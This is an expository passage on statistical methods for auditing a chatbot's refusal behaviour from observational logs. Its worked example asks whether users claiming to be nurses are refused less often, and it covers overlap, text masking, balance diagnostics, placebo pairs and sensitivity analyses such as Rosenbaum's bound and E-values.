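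If each attribute instead appears in half of the nurses' messages but still in 10% of the others, the unmatched share rises to 94%. An uneven spread lowers the unmatched share only when both groups' messages are concentrated in the same combinations of attributes.

Matching on a propensity score avoids empty combinations, although it did poorly in Gat and colleagues' tests.

### Why more text means fewer partners

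D'Amour and colleagues describe a tension between two assumptions that observational studies need. Adjusting for more attributes makes it more plausible that no confounder is missing, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, which pushes propensity scores toward 0 and 1.

A classifier can predict whether a message contains the claim by combining many attributes that are each only weakly associated with it. Suppose a log has equal numbers of messages with and without the claim, and each attribute appears in 55% of the first group and 45% of the second, independently of the others. A classifier that uses one attribute is right 55% of the time. With 100 attributes it is right about 84% of the time, and with 400 about 98%.

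This accuracy limits how many messages can satisfy strict overlap. D'Amour and colleagues prove that

share of messages with η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η is at most (1 − accuracy) / η

where the accuracy is that of the best possible classifier. With 400 attributes and η = 0.1, the limit is 22%, and the actual share in this example is about 7%. Any real classifier is at most as accurate as the best one, so its error rate also gives a valid upper limit. An auditor can therefore train one on the matching attributes and learn how bad the problem is before sending the model any messages.

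They also prove that, under strict overlap, the average difference between the two groups must shrink toward zero as attributes are added, unless the attributes are strongly correlated. This could be less of a problem for text, because hundreds of word counts may mostly reflect a few underlying factors, such as the drug and the reason for asking, and overlap in those factors can be enough.

Overlap fails completely when an auditor matches on the full text, because the text shows whether the claim is present, which makes every propensity score exactly 0 or 1. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) call this violation only apparent, because the auditor doesn't need to adjust for the whole text. The auditor can leave out words that reveal the claim but don't otherwise affect the outcome.

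### Keeping the confounders and removing the concept

Gui and Veitch keep only the information in each text that helps predict the outcome. They train a language model to predict two numbers for each text x: Q(1, x), the expected outcome if the text has the concept, and Q(0, x), the expected outcome if it doesn't. They adjust for these two numbers instead of the text. In the nurse audit, this would mean comparing messages that the chatbot is expected to refuse equally often, apart from any effect of the claim.

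They tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true effect. Across eight settings, with a true effect of either 0 or 1, the average error ranged from 0.002 to 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for a simpler method that used the predictions without propensity scores. The 95% confidence intervals were still too narrow, containing the true effect in only 57% to 87% of runs.

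The method also involves training a predictor on outcomes, which conflicts with Stuart's advice to finish the matching before looking at any outcomes. An auditor could train the predictor on a separate set of messages, but would have to do this again for each model.

A newer approach removes the concept from the embeddings. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* for experiments on texts that language models write. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can name, such as insults or Marxism. They strengthened one feature at a time while a model wrote replies to political ads, Reddit comments or remarks at city council meetings. They used 25 strengths for each feature and produced 607,500 texts.

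Strengthening one feature can change others too, so the researchers wanted to adjust for the rest of the text. The embeddings, however, predicted the treatment almost perfectly. They therefore predicted each of the embedding's numbers xⱼ from the treatment T and kept only what was left over:

x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − (prediction of xⱼ from T)

The bias after adjusting for such a stripped embedding is provably at most 2Lδ, where δ is the largest remaining difference between the groups in their other features and L is how sharply the outcome can respond to those features. This bound is again an effect multiplied by an imbalance.

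In the simulations, the true average effect was 5. Adjusting for the original embeddings gave an average error of about 4, because the embeddings absorbed most of the effect. Stripping them reduced the error to between 1.2 and 1.6, depending on which model wrote the texts. Dropping the direction in which the embeddings varied most reduced it slightly more, to between 1.0 and 1.2. Stripping could fail completely for features that responded weakly to the strengthening, with an average error of 379 on texts by Alibaba's Qwen.

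These simulations are weak evidence that stripping works in an audit of natural text. Feldman and colleagues computed the outcomes from the stripped embeddings, so there was little confounding left for the method to miss, whereas a real log may contain a lot. In the earlier example, high-risk wording appears in 20% of nurses' messages and 40% of their partners', and the claim has no effect. If wording is coded as 1 or 0, stripping subtracts 0.2 from each nurse's value and 0.4 from each partner's, so both groups average zero. A linear regression that adjusts for the original variable correctly gives an effect of zero for the claim, but adjusting for the stripped variable instead still gives the spurious 8-point gap.

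Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, found the same failure with LEACE, a method that erases all linear information about a concept. They applied it to simulated documents in which topics confounded the comparison and the true effect was 0.5. After erasure, the estimates were off by 0.110 on average, the same error as with no adjustment. A confounder is by definition correlated with the concept, so erasing everything that predicts the concept also erases the confounders.

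They instead mask the words that define the concept before computing any representation of the text. This reduced the error in the simulation to about 0.009. They also compared masking with Gui and Veitch's method on about 13,500 Amazon reviews of health products, where the treatment was whether a review used positive or negative words. Only 2–6% of the reviews had a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9 with Gui and Veitch's method, compared with 87–98% with masking. Masking removed 81–94% of the confounding bias in three of four settings and 57% in the fourth.

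Neubrander and colleagues prove that deleting the words preserves overlap if the remaining text reveals nothing about the concept beyond what the confounders do. Replacing the words with a placeholder doesn't guarantee this. In the nurse audit, the placeholder would appear only in messages that had contained the claim, so it would reveal the concept just as the claim did. The auditor should therefore delete the phrase without leaving a placeholder or other trace.

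Masking works well for claims that people make in a few recognizable words, but it is much harder to apply to politeness or dialect, which can run through every sentence.

Even without the claim, a nurse's message may be easy to recognize from its abbreviations. If the model reacts to abbreviations, the overlap problem is real and the auditor has to find other users who write that way. If the model ignores them, matching on them needlessly rules out usable matches. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, show that irrelevant words can make overlap look worse than it is. In their simulation, treatment depended on one underlying confounder and overlap was good, but the propensity scores became more extreme as they added noisy proxies for that confounder.

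Their remedy is to keep a small set of words that still accounts for the confounding. To check the set, they predict the treatment and the outcome from those words and test whether the two sets of prediction errors are related. If they are, the words miss some of the confounding, though unrelated errors don't prove that the words are sufficient. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) offers separate measures of how much a representation leaves out and how well it preserves overlap.

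### What trimming leaves out

The usual response to inputs without a match is to drop them, which is called trimming. The result describes only the inputs that remain. D'Amour and colleagues point out that trimming changes the quantity being estimated, unless the effect is the same for everyone.

In a safety audit the effect probably isn't the same for everyone, and the inputs without partners may be the ones that matter most. Suppose the log has 1,000 nurses' messages:

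| Kind of question | Nurses' messages | With a match | Refused with the claim | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 855 | 3% | 5% |
| Dangerous | 100 | 20 | 10% | 40% |

The claim lowers refusals by 4.8 percentage points on average across all 1,000 messages, but by only 2.6 across the 875 with a match. Even with a match rate of 87.5%, the averages differ this much because the unmatched messages include 80 of the 100 dangerous questions, on which the claim lowers refusals by 30 points.

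A report of the audit should therefore describe the dropped messages as well as count them, at least by topic, drug and level of risk. It should also use a simple rule to define which messages the result covers. For example, "questions about the 40 most common oral drugs" is clearer than "nurses' messages that had a match". *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) aims for a similarly clear definition of a study population among patients with severe sepsis. A simple rule may exclude some messages that did have a match.

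An auditor can still run the model on the dropped messages once the pairs are final. In the example, the model refuses 7.5% of them. Their refusal rate without the claim is unknown but must lie between 0% and 100%. Combining these extremes with the matched pairs shows that the claim lowers refusals across the whole log by 1.4 to 13.9 points, before allowing for sampling error. The range is wide, but it excludes zero and requires no assumption about the missing partners.

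### Coarser matches and edited partners

Coarser matching keeps more inputs because it requires less similarity. An auditor might accept any message under 50 words instead of requiring the same ten-word range, or group drugs by type. If length hardly affects refusals, the wider range barely distorts the comparison.

Coarsening an attribute that affects refusals can produce a larger error than trimming. Suppose the auditor stops matching on risk, and the 80 unmatched dangerous questions are paired with routine ones. The model refuses 10% of the dangerous questions and 5% of their partners, so the claim appears to raise refusals by 5 points when it lowers them by 30. If the 45 unmatched routine questions are paired with good matches, the estimated drop for the whole log is 2.0 points, which is further from the true drop of 4.8 than the trimmed estimate of 2.6.

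Deleting the claim can create the missing match for the infusion-pump question, which still makes sense without it, but not for the question about what a nurse may do without a doctor's order. In the example, accurate edits of the 125 unmatched messages would bring the estimate back to 4.8 points. If the edits captured only half of the effect, perhaps because the clinical shorthand still suggested a nurse, the estimate would be 3.6, still closer to 4.8 than the estimates from trimming or coarser matching.

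Gat and colleagues showed that a matching method can pick out a good edit when one is available. When they added human-written edits to the restaurant reviews the method could choose from, its average error fell from 0.52 to 0.09. They had used the same edits to define the correct answers, so 0.09 is weak evidence of how accurate edits are in general. The drop in error also suggests that a matcher free to choose between edits and natural messages will pick edits almost every time. An auditor who wants mostly natural pairs should offer edits only for messages with no acceptable natural match.

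The auditor should also report the estimates from natural and edited pairs separately, since edits usually target only the direct effect. The auditor can check how much this matters by deleting the claim from some messages that have natural partners and comparing the two estimates. Close agreement makes the edits of unmatched messages more credible, although it may not hold for rare and dangerous questions.

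## Checking that the matched texts are alike

After pairing the messages, the auditor runs a balance check, which compares the nurses' messages with their partners on every feature that was recorded or can be computed from the text. A bad result shows that the matching has failed, but a good result is weaker evidence that it worked, because the two groups may still differ on features outside the check. For example, the pairs that produced the false 8-point gap were perfectly balanced on drug, kind of question, length and language.

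A feature included in the check can still be a poor measure of the one that matters. In a simulation for *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026), the analyst saw only distorted versions of the four true confounders. One standard method balanced the distorted versions well but left the true confounders unbalanced and produced badly biased estimates. In the nurse audit, "kind of question" is a similarly imperfect measure of how dangerous a question is.

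### Checking before running the model

The auditor should finish the matching and these checks before running the model on the pairs, because it is easier to reject a dataset before anyone has seen an interesting result. Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, warns that researchers will often have to reject a dataset because it lacks key variables or overlap.

The order also matters because people examine unwelcome results more closely. An auditor who expects the claim to lower refusals and finds a drop of 8 points sees little reason to search for a missing feature. If refusals had risen by 8 points, the same auditor would probably have looked for a confounder.

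*Protocols for Observational Studies* (Small, 2024) describes this temptation in a study of high school football. The researchers expected to find that playing harmed mental functioning later in life. They published their matches and analysis plan before estimating any effects, then found no significant effect on cognition and slightly less depression among the players. Small thinks that without the plan, they would have run more analyses to see if the result changed, but might not have if it had supported their hypothesis.

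### The standardized mean difference

The usual measure of balance is the standardized mean difference, or SMD. It divides the difference between two group averages by a typical standard deviation:

SMD = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / √[ (s₁² + s₀²) / 2 ]

Here x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the feature's averages among the nurses' messages and their partners, and s₁² and s₀² are its variances. A partner matched to two of the nurses' messages counts twice. For a yes-or-no feature, the average is the share p of messages that have it, and the variance is p(1 − p).

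Suppose someone now labels the matched messages for high-risk wording and finds it in 20% of the nurses' messages and 40% of their partners'. The variances are 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 and 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, so

SMD = (0.20 − 0.40) / √[ (0.16 + 0.24) / 2 ] = −0.20 / 0.447 = −0.45

The sign only shows which group has more of the feature. An absolute value of 0.45 is far above 0.1, the most common threshold for a meaningful imbalance.

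The auditor therefore matches again, this time also requiring both messages in a pair to have the same kind of wording. With 1,000 pairs, the nurses' group has 200 high-risk messages and the old comparison group had 400. The new one has 200, which makes the SMD zero. The model still refuses 18% of the nurses' messages, but its refusal rate for the partners' messages falls from 26% to

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 18%

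and the 8-point gap is gone. The auditor then has to recalculate the SMDs for all the other features, because new partners can upset a balance that the old ones had. Estimates can also be sensitive to such additions. When *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) added a measure of censorship-related keywords to several methods of adjusting for text, the estimate from text matching was the least stable.

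### What the 0.1 threshold means

Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, notes that researchers have no clear consensus on a threshold for the standardized mean difference (SMD). Small describes 0.1 as desirable but accepted 0.2 in another study. *AI Psychosis* (2026), which matched social media users on their language, used 0.25 and reported that the mean SMD fell from 0.30 to 0.10. A mean can hide one large imbalance, so the largest SMD is worth reporting too.

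Austin suggests that the acceptable imbalance depends on how strongly a feature predicts the outcome. The bias equals the feature's effect times its imbalance. If 20% of nurses' messages and 24% of their partners' have high-risk wording, the SMD is just under 0.1, but with an effect of 0.40 the bias is 0.40 × 0.04, or 1.6 points. A feature found in 1% of one group and none of the other has a larger SMD, 0.14, but can't bias the refusal rate by more than 1 point. It therefore helps to report the difference in shares next to each SMD.

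*The Power of Prognosis* (2022) proposes a balance test that weights the difference in each feature by how well that feature predicts the outcome. An auditor could estimate these weights by running the model on messages that are not in any pair, without seeing the outputs for the matched pairs.

Chance also produces imbalances. According to Austin, if two independent groups of n messages come from populations with the same average, 95% of SMDs for a continuous feature will fall within

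±1.96 × √(2/n)

This range is ±0.28 with 100 messages per group and narrows to ±0.1 only at about 770 per group. The formula is only a rough guide because matching makes the groups less independent. But even a chance imbalance can distort the estimate from that set of pairs, so the auditor should correct it if the feature matters.

For this reason, a significance test is a poor substitute for the SMD. With 1,000 messages in each group, a difference between 20% and 40% is highly significant. With 25 in each group, the same difference has a p-value of about 0.12, so an auditor could seem to improve the balance by discarding messages. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* examined 894 papers from high-ranking medical journals and found that about a fifth reported no balance check at all. Among the rest, significance tests were the most common check.

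Groups with equal averages can still differ. If every nurse's message has 20 words, while half the partners' messages have 5 and half have 35, both groups average 20 words. Austin recommends comparing variances and plotting the distributions as well as comparing averages.

### Comparing words and embeddings

The auditor could calculate the SMD of 0.45 only because someone had labeled high-risk wording. Comparing the texts themselves can suggest features that nobody has thought to label.

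A simple first step is to count how many messages in each group contain each word or short phrase, leaving out the claim, and then sort the words and phrases by standardized mean difference (SMD). If "dangerous" and "too much" are near the top, the auditor has found the wording problem and can label it properly.

Mozer and colleagues give an example from a study of whether a heart ultrasound affected survival in 2,401 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The word Lasix, a drug for heart failure, appeared in the admission notes of 10% of patients who had the scan and 28% of those who did not, an SMD of about 0.47. Matching on the patients' numerical records reduced this imbalance only slightly, while matching on the notes as well reduced it considerably. However, the estimated difference in survival hardly changed, going from 4.8 to 5.0 percentage points, so a large imbalance can have little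 effect on the result.

With thousands of words, some will always look unbalanced. If 1,000 common words are equally frequent in both populations and the audit has 100 pairs, chance alone will push roughly 480 of them past an SMD of 0.1. With 1,000 pairs, the number is about 25. Studies with many features have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Secondhand Stress* (2026) checked 518 features and reduced the largest SMD from 0.41 to 0.13. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), 12 of 843 features still had SMDs above 0.2 after adjustment, but repeating the analysis without those features gave similar results. In an audit, the list of words is therefore more useful for deciding what to read than as a pass-or-fail test.

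The auditor can also use embeddings to calculate the cosine similarity within each pair and compare it with the similarity of randomly paired messages, which shows whether matching brought the texts closer together. Another check is to compare the average embedding of each group. The auditor needs both comparisons because pairs can be very similar and still all differ in the same direction, for instance if every message in one group contains one extra alarming word.

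An embedding can only reveal differences that it preserves. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) points out that researchers who adjust for an embedding assume it preserves the text's confounding content, and that nobody has established this for pretrained embeddings. Checking the pairs with the embedding used to match them is also somewhat circular, so a different embedding makes a better test.

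The features left out of the matching are often the most informative to check. *Beyond Importance* (2026) checked such features in 500 matched pairs of factual prompts given to GPT-2, a small language model. Prompt length was balanced, but the type of fact was not.

### Training a classifier to tell the groups apart

All these checks measure one feature at a time, or an average, so they can miss differences in how features combine. Suppose half the messages in each group are about morphine and half about paracetamol, and half in each group mention a large dose. The table of SMDs would show perfect balance even if the nurses' large doses were all of paracetamol and the other users' were all of morphine, which would badly confound the comparison.

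Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016), in *The Classification Permutation Test*, propose training a classifier to predict which group each case belongs to. If the groups are alike, it should do no better than chance. They estimate chance performance by shuffling the group labels many times, retraining the classifier and recording its accuracy each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the classifier does at least as well as it did with the real labels. A flexible classifier may memorize the data, but this doesn't bias the comparison because it will memorize the shuffled data too. For matched pairs, the shuffle should swap labels only within each pair.

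A published study of the bombing of villages in Chechnya matched bombed villages with others. The two groups looked almost completely balanced on each variable separately, but the test's classifier could still tell them apart significantly better than chance.

As with propensity scores, the auditor first has to delete the words that state the concept, because those words would reveal the answer. Accuracy above chance on the remaining text can then have two explanations.

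One is a real imbalance. If high-risk wording is the only difference, the best strategy is to guess "partner" for every message that has it and "nurse" for the rest. That guess is correct for 80% of the nurses' messages and 40% of their partners', or 60% overall. Although 60% is close to chance, this imbalance produced the 8-point gap.

The other explanation is that traces of the concept remain. Deleting "I'm a nurse and" might leave messages that begin with a lower-case letter, which a classifier can learn to recognize almost perfectly. The model under audit receives the original messages, so this trace cannot affect the results. It is harder to decide whether phrases such as "my patient" or "on our ward" are traces, because they imply the claim without stating it. According to *Confounder Parsing for Text Matching*, the general task of removing the treatment from a text and keeping only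 the confounders is nontrivial.

Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations, so the auditor has to look at the words the classifier relies on. If they are leftovers from the deletion, the auditor can clean them up and retrain the classifier. If they are phrases like "my patient", the auditor must decide whether they are part of the claim or only accompany it, then delete them in the first case and match on them in the second. If they are words like "dangerous", the auditor needs to rematch the pairs.

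Accuracy close to chance is reassuring only if the classifier had enough messages to learn from and could represent the relevant features. A classifier that only counts words may miss sarcasm or an implied threat that a large language model would detect.

### Asking people to rate the matches

People can notice similarities and differences that are hard to turn into a number. Mozer and colleagues used human ratings to compare 130 procedures for matching Fox News and CNN articles.

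The researchers could not get ratings for every pair, so they drew a weighted sample of 505. It included at least four pairs from every procedure that had found any, and 50 pairs that no procedure had chosen, as a reference point for the scores. They recruited 505 people online and trained them with three examples. Each person rated a series of pairs from 0 (unrelated articles) to 10 (articles about exactly the same event). The researchers removed 52 people who had failed an attention check, then averaged the remaining ratings for each pair. In earlier pilot surveys, average ratings from two groups of people had correlated at 0.85.

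The procedures varied widely in both the number and the quality of their matches:

| Representation of the text | Matching rule | Pairs found | Estimated quality (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 topics | Same range for each topic, 2 ranges | 1,605 | 1.41 |
| 30 topics | Same range for each topic, 3 ranges | 50 | 5.69 |
| Weighted word counts | Cosine similarity | 582 | 7.06 |

The procedure that found the most pairs produced some of the worst matches. Finer ranges improved the matches but left hardly any. Cosine similarity on word counts avoided this trade-off and was less sensitive to choices such as how to weight rare words.

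Mozer and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict the ratings from 104 automatic measures of distance. On 472 new pairs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with people's ratings. An auditor could similarly have people rate a few hundred pairs and use a model to score the rest.

The raters judged whether two articles covered the same event, so these results show which methods find such articles. Two messages about the maximum dose of morphine might get a 10 on that scale even if one sounds much more dangerous. For the nurse audit, it would be better to ask raters whether a pharmacist would have the same reasons to hesitate before answering both messages, and the raters would need some medical knowledge. In the sepsis study, Mozer and colleagues judged that ordinary raters could not assess the notes, so they measured how many clinical concepts two notes shared, using a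 list they had prepared with medical professionals.

### Reading a few pairs closely

Ratings measure how good the matches are, but the auditor also needs to know what is wrong with the bad ones. In *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (2020), Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen recommend reading matched documents side by side to check whether the summary used for matching leaves out an important distinction, such as the one between a parade and a protest, or whether the matching rule is too loose.

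Small describes a case in which reading revealed missing variables. Researchers studied whether police who confiscate a gun after a domestic violence incident reduce later calls for help. Officers had removed the gun in 52 of 220 incidents in Philadelphia in 2013. The researchers matched these with other incidents on 12 variables from the police form, such as whether the suspect had fled, and all the SMDs were below 0.2.

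The officers had also written a short account of each incident. Reading them all would have taken too long, so the researchers used an algorithm to pick five pairs that were exceptionally close on the recorded variables. They noticed that the incidents in these pairs differed in whether the suspect had threatened to kill or shoot someone and whether children were involved. Both could influence an officer's decision, but neither was on the form. The researchers searched all the accounts for words such as "kill", "baby" and "pregnant", allowing for one wrong letter, and matched again with the two new variables. The estimated effect rose slightly and the confidence interval was similar, which made the researchers more confident in the original result.

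Choosing the closest pairs saves time because the recorded variables cannot explain the differences that remain. In the nurse audit, five pairs would probably be enough to notice the wording. If the wording of one message in a pair is unrelated to the wording of the other, 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 44% of pairs differ in wording, so the chance that at least one pair in five differs is 94%. But five pairs are too few to show that the wording is more common in one group. For that, the auditor has to label the feature in all the messages and calculate its SMD. Readers, like labelers, should see copies without the claim.

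### A full assessment of matched papers

*Association between author metadata and acceptance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combines several of these checks in a study of whether area chairs at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, treat authors from prominent institutions differently. Area chairs make the final decisions on papers and can see the authors' names, although reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper.

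They used 5,313 borderline submissions from 2017 to 2022, with average ratings between 5 and 7. They paired each of the 1,585 papers from the top 30% by institutional ranking with one of the other 3,728. The two papers in a pair had the same or nearly the same ratings and year of submission, and abstracts with similar embeddings. The matching also made the mix of topics the same in both groups. A selection from their balance table shows how the groups changed:

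| Feature | Top 30% | All others | SMD before | Matched papers | SMD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted in 2017 | 8.1% | 2.9% | 0.23 | 5.8% | 0.10 |
| Topic: federated or distributed learning | 16.4% | 9.9% | 0.19 | 16.4% | 0 |
| Main keyword: deep learning | 15.3% | 10.5% | 0.14 | 15.0% | 0.01 |
| Fluency score from a language model | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Number of references | 42.2 | 42.5 | 0.02 | 41.0 | 0.07 |

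After matching, all but one of the SMDs were below 0.1, although the balance on references had become slightly worse. For papers with three reviewers, the median cosine similarity was 0.80 within pairs, compared with 0.71 before matching. The groups did not differ significantly in the classification permutation test (p = 0.19 for papers with three reviewers and 0.64 for those with four). Chen and colleagues also showed that the estimated propensity scores had similar distributions in the two groups, but Austin regards that comparison as uninformative.

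The area chairs accepted 51.2% of the papers from top institutions and 53.7% of their matches. In 178 pairs they accepted only the paper from the top institution, and in 218 only its match, which gives an odds ratio of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00). A stricter comparison of 1,051 pairs, with larger gaps in ranking, gave 0.83 (0.64 to 1.07). This is weak evidence of a slight disadvantage for prominent institutions.

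Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden feature could explain the difference in acceptance. If the matched papers were more novel than their ratings suggested, area chairs may have accepted more of them for that reason. None of the checks could rule this out, because no variable recorded novelty directly and the embeddings covered only the abstracts. The ratings may also have been biased already, since some reviewers could have learned from preprints who wrote the papers.

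### Placebo pairs

In a model audit, the auditor can also run the model on placebo pairs, in which both messages have the same concept value. For example, the auditor can match messages without the claim to each other, using the same rules as for the main pairs. The claim can't explain any difference in the model's responses to these pairs. The responses also don't reveal the claim's effect, so the auditor can look at them before running the main comparison. This check was not possible for ICLR because nobody could resubmit the papers to the same area chairs.

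Placebo pairs show how much the model's responses to matched texts differ even when the texts share the attribute being tested, much as paraphrases show how much responses change when an edit preserves meaning. Suppose the difference in refusal rates has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across placebo pairs. A single pair of messages then provides almost no evidence about the claim, but the average difference over 500 independent placebo pairs will usually fall within 2.6 points of zero. The auditor can also compare placebo pairs with randomly paired messages. If the standard deviation is 30 points for both, the metadata probably record little that affects refusals, and the auditor should look for better attributes to match on.

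This kind of placebo pair cannot reveal the imbalance in high-risk wording, because both messages come from the same group of users. The average difference would be close to zero, so the false 8-point gap in the main comparison would look even more convincing. To detect the bias, the auditor needs two groups that both lack the claim but differ in the suspected confounder.

The football researchers planned a comparison like this after a collaborator objected that "depressed poets don't play football." They worried that people who enjoy sport might be less prone to depression whether or not they played football, so they used two control groups: men who had played only non-collision sports and men who had played no sport. Similar outcomes in these groups would suggest that an interest in sport was not an important confounder.

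In the nurse audit, some users who say they are nurses in one conversation will not mention it in another. The auditor can match their messages from the conversations that omit the claim with messages from users who never make it. If high-risk wording again appears in 20% of the nurses' messages and 40% of the other users' messages, the model will refuse the nurses 8 percentage points less often, even though neither group's messages contain the claim. A gap near zero would be reassuring, but not conclusive, because nurses may word their questions differently when they mention their job. The check also requires a log that links each user's conversations, which rules out LMSYS-Chat-1M.

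## How strong a hidden feature would have to be

After the balance checks, a sensitivity analysis deals with the features those checks could not cover. It calculates how strongly a hidden feature would have to be linked to both the concept and the model's output to produce the audit's result by itself.

Suppose nobody in the nurse audit has noticed the difference in high-risk wording yet. The auditor has 1,000 independent pairs, balanced on drug, kind of question, length and language, and has run each message once. The model refused 180 of the nurses' messages and 260 of the messages paired with them, a gap of 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 11.6).

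Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, describe a version that readers can do without the data. The reader takes the end of the interval closer to zero, which here is 4.4 points away from it. Before the interval could include zero, hidden features would have to make the model refuse the partners' messages at least 4.4 points more often than the nurses' messages, even if no nurse had mentioned the job. The reader then judges whether such features are likely.

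This reasoning goes back to 1959, when the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered the suggestion that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers died of lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers, so to explain the difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Geneticists later found variants that affect both, but two copies raised the odds of lung cancer by a factor of only 1.7. Zhang and Small contrast this with a study in which pregnant women who consumed moderate amounts of caffeine had 2.3 times the risk of a low-birth-weight baby. The lower confidence limit was only 1.1, so a weak hidden factor could have made the result statistically insignificant, and a later randomized trial of decaffeinated coffee found no effect.

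### Rosenbaum's bound for matched pairs

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a sensitivity analysis for matched data. Hasegawa and Small (2017) explain how it works for yes-or-no outcomes, such as refusals, in *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data*.

The test uses only the pairs in which the model refused one message and answered the other. The nurse audit has 346 such pairs. The model refused the partner's message in 213 of them and the nurse's in 133. If neither the claim nor any hidden feature mattered, each message would be equally likely to be the one refused, and the auditor would expect 173 pairs of each kind. A count of 213 is 4.3 standard deviations above that.

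A hidden feature can make one message in a pair more likely than the other to contain the claim. Rosenbaum's Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which it can multiply those odds. If the claim has no effect, the probability p that the refused message is the partner's must then satisfy

1/(1 + Γ) ≤ p ≤ Γ/(1 + Γ)

The auditor repeats the test with p at its upper limit:

z = (213 − 346p) / √[346p(1 − p)]

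| Γ | p | Expected pairs with only the partner refused | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 173 | 4.30 |
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 189 | 2.62 |
| 1.34 | 0.57 | 198 | 1.62 |
| 1.6 | 0.62 | 213 | 0.01 |

A one-sided test at the 5% level requires z to be at least 1.645, so the result stops being significant at a Γ of about 1.34. With the same proportions, 10,000 pairs would raise this threshold only to 1.51, and no number of pairs could raise it above 213/133, or 1.60.

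High-risk wording appears in 20% of the nurses' messages and 40% of their partners'. Those are odds of 0.25 and 0.67, which give an odds ratio of 2.67, twice the threshold. An auditor who thinks a feature this strong could be hidden in the messages has no good reason to attribute the gap to the claim.

Γ on its own describes a feature that almost completely determines which message the model refuses. Duan, Engelman and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, use a more realistic reading called amplification, which splits Γ into two strengths:

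Γ = (ΛΔ + 1) / (Λ + Δ)

Λ is the feature's odds ratio with the concept, and Δ is its odds ratio with the outcome. The model refuses 50% of messages with high-risk wording and 10% of the rest, so Δ is 9. With Λ at 2.67, Γ is 2.14, well above the threshold of 1.34. That threshold corresponds to a feature that multiplies the odds of both the concept and the outcome by about 2.2.

### Worst pairs and average pairs

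This calculation may be too pessimistic, because it gives every pair the worst bias that Γ allows. In the nurse audit, both messages have the same kind of wording in 56% of pairs, so wording can't bias those pairs. Yet a single pair with an extreme bias is enough to make the true Γ enormous.

Hasegawa and Small encountered this problem with a study of 699 drivers who had been in collisions, which compared each driver's phone use just before the crash with their use at an earlier time. In the most cautious comparison, the association remained significant up to a Γ of 2.4. But some drivers had probably not been driving at the earlier time and would have used a landline then. For them, any mobile call was almost certain to fall in the period before the crash, so the worst-case bias was practically infinite and no association could have remained significant under it.

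They prove that the same calculation is valid for the average bias when outcomes are yes-or-no. The researcher averages p over the pairs and converts the average to odds. A survey suggested that 65% of drivers had been driving at the earlier time. If p is 0.5 for them and 1 for the rest, the average is 0.675 and the odds are about 2.1. This is below 2.4, so the finding holds despite this particular source of bias.

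The nurse audit's result does not hold when the bias is measured as an average. The claim has no effect in this example, so the wording produced the whole imbalance of 213 to 133, which is an average bias of 1.60. That is much lower than 2.67 but still higher than 1.34.

The proof does not cover all outcomes. An auditor who compares refusal rates over ten runs with a rank-based test still has to assume the worst case.

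### The E-value

Another common method uses risk ratios. In the nurse audit, the model refuses the partners' messages 1.44 times as often as the nurses' (26/18).

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe a hidden feature by two numbers. R₁ is how many times as common the feature is in one group as in the other, and R₂ is how many times as likely it makes the outcome. If the concept has no effect, the largest risk ratio that the feature can create is

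B = R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

The formula is easy to derive for a yes-or-no feature. Let the feature appear in a share q of the nurses' messages and R₁q of their partners'. If the model refuses a share a of the messages without it, the two groups' refusal rates are

nurses: a[1 + (R₂ − 1)q]

partners: a[1 + (R₂ − 1)R₁q]

The ratio of the second to the first grows with q. But R₁q is a share and can't exceed 1, so q can be at most 1/R₁. Setting q to 1/R₁ gives B as the ratio's upper limit. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the same limit holds for features with many values and for several features together.

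High-risk wording is twice as common in the partners' messages as in the nurses' and makes refusal five times as likely, which gives B = 10/6 = 1.67. This is more than 1.44, so the wording could account for the whole result. The wording doesn't produce the full 1.67 because that would require all of the partners' messages and half of the nurses' to have high-risk wording.

The E-value sets R₁ and R₂ equal and asks how large they must be for B to reach the observed risk ratio RR:

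E = RR + √[RR(RR − 1)]

For the nurse audit this is 1.44 + 0.80, or about 2.25. The two strengths don't both have to reach this number. The wording's R₁ is only 2, but at that R₁ any R₂ of 2.6 or more is enough, and the wording's R₂ is 5.

*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends also giving the E-value for the confidence limit, which shows how little confounding would make the result compatible with no effect. The risk ratio's 95% interval is 1.22 to 1.71, and the E-value for its lower limit is 1.74. The guidelines also recommend naming suspected confounders. An auditor who starts from a difference in refusal rates can convert it to a risk ratio as above, by dividing one rate by the other, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* also advises.

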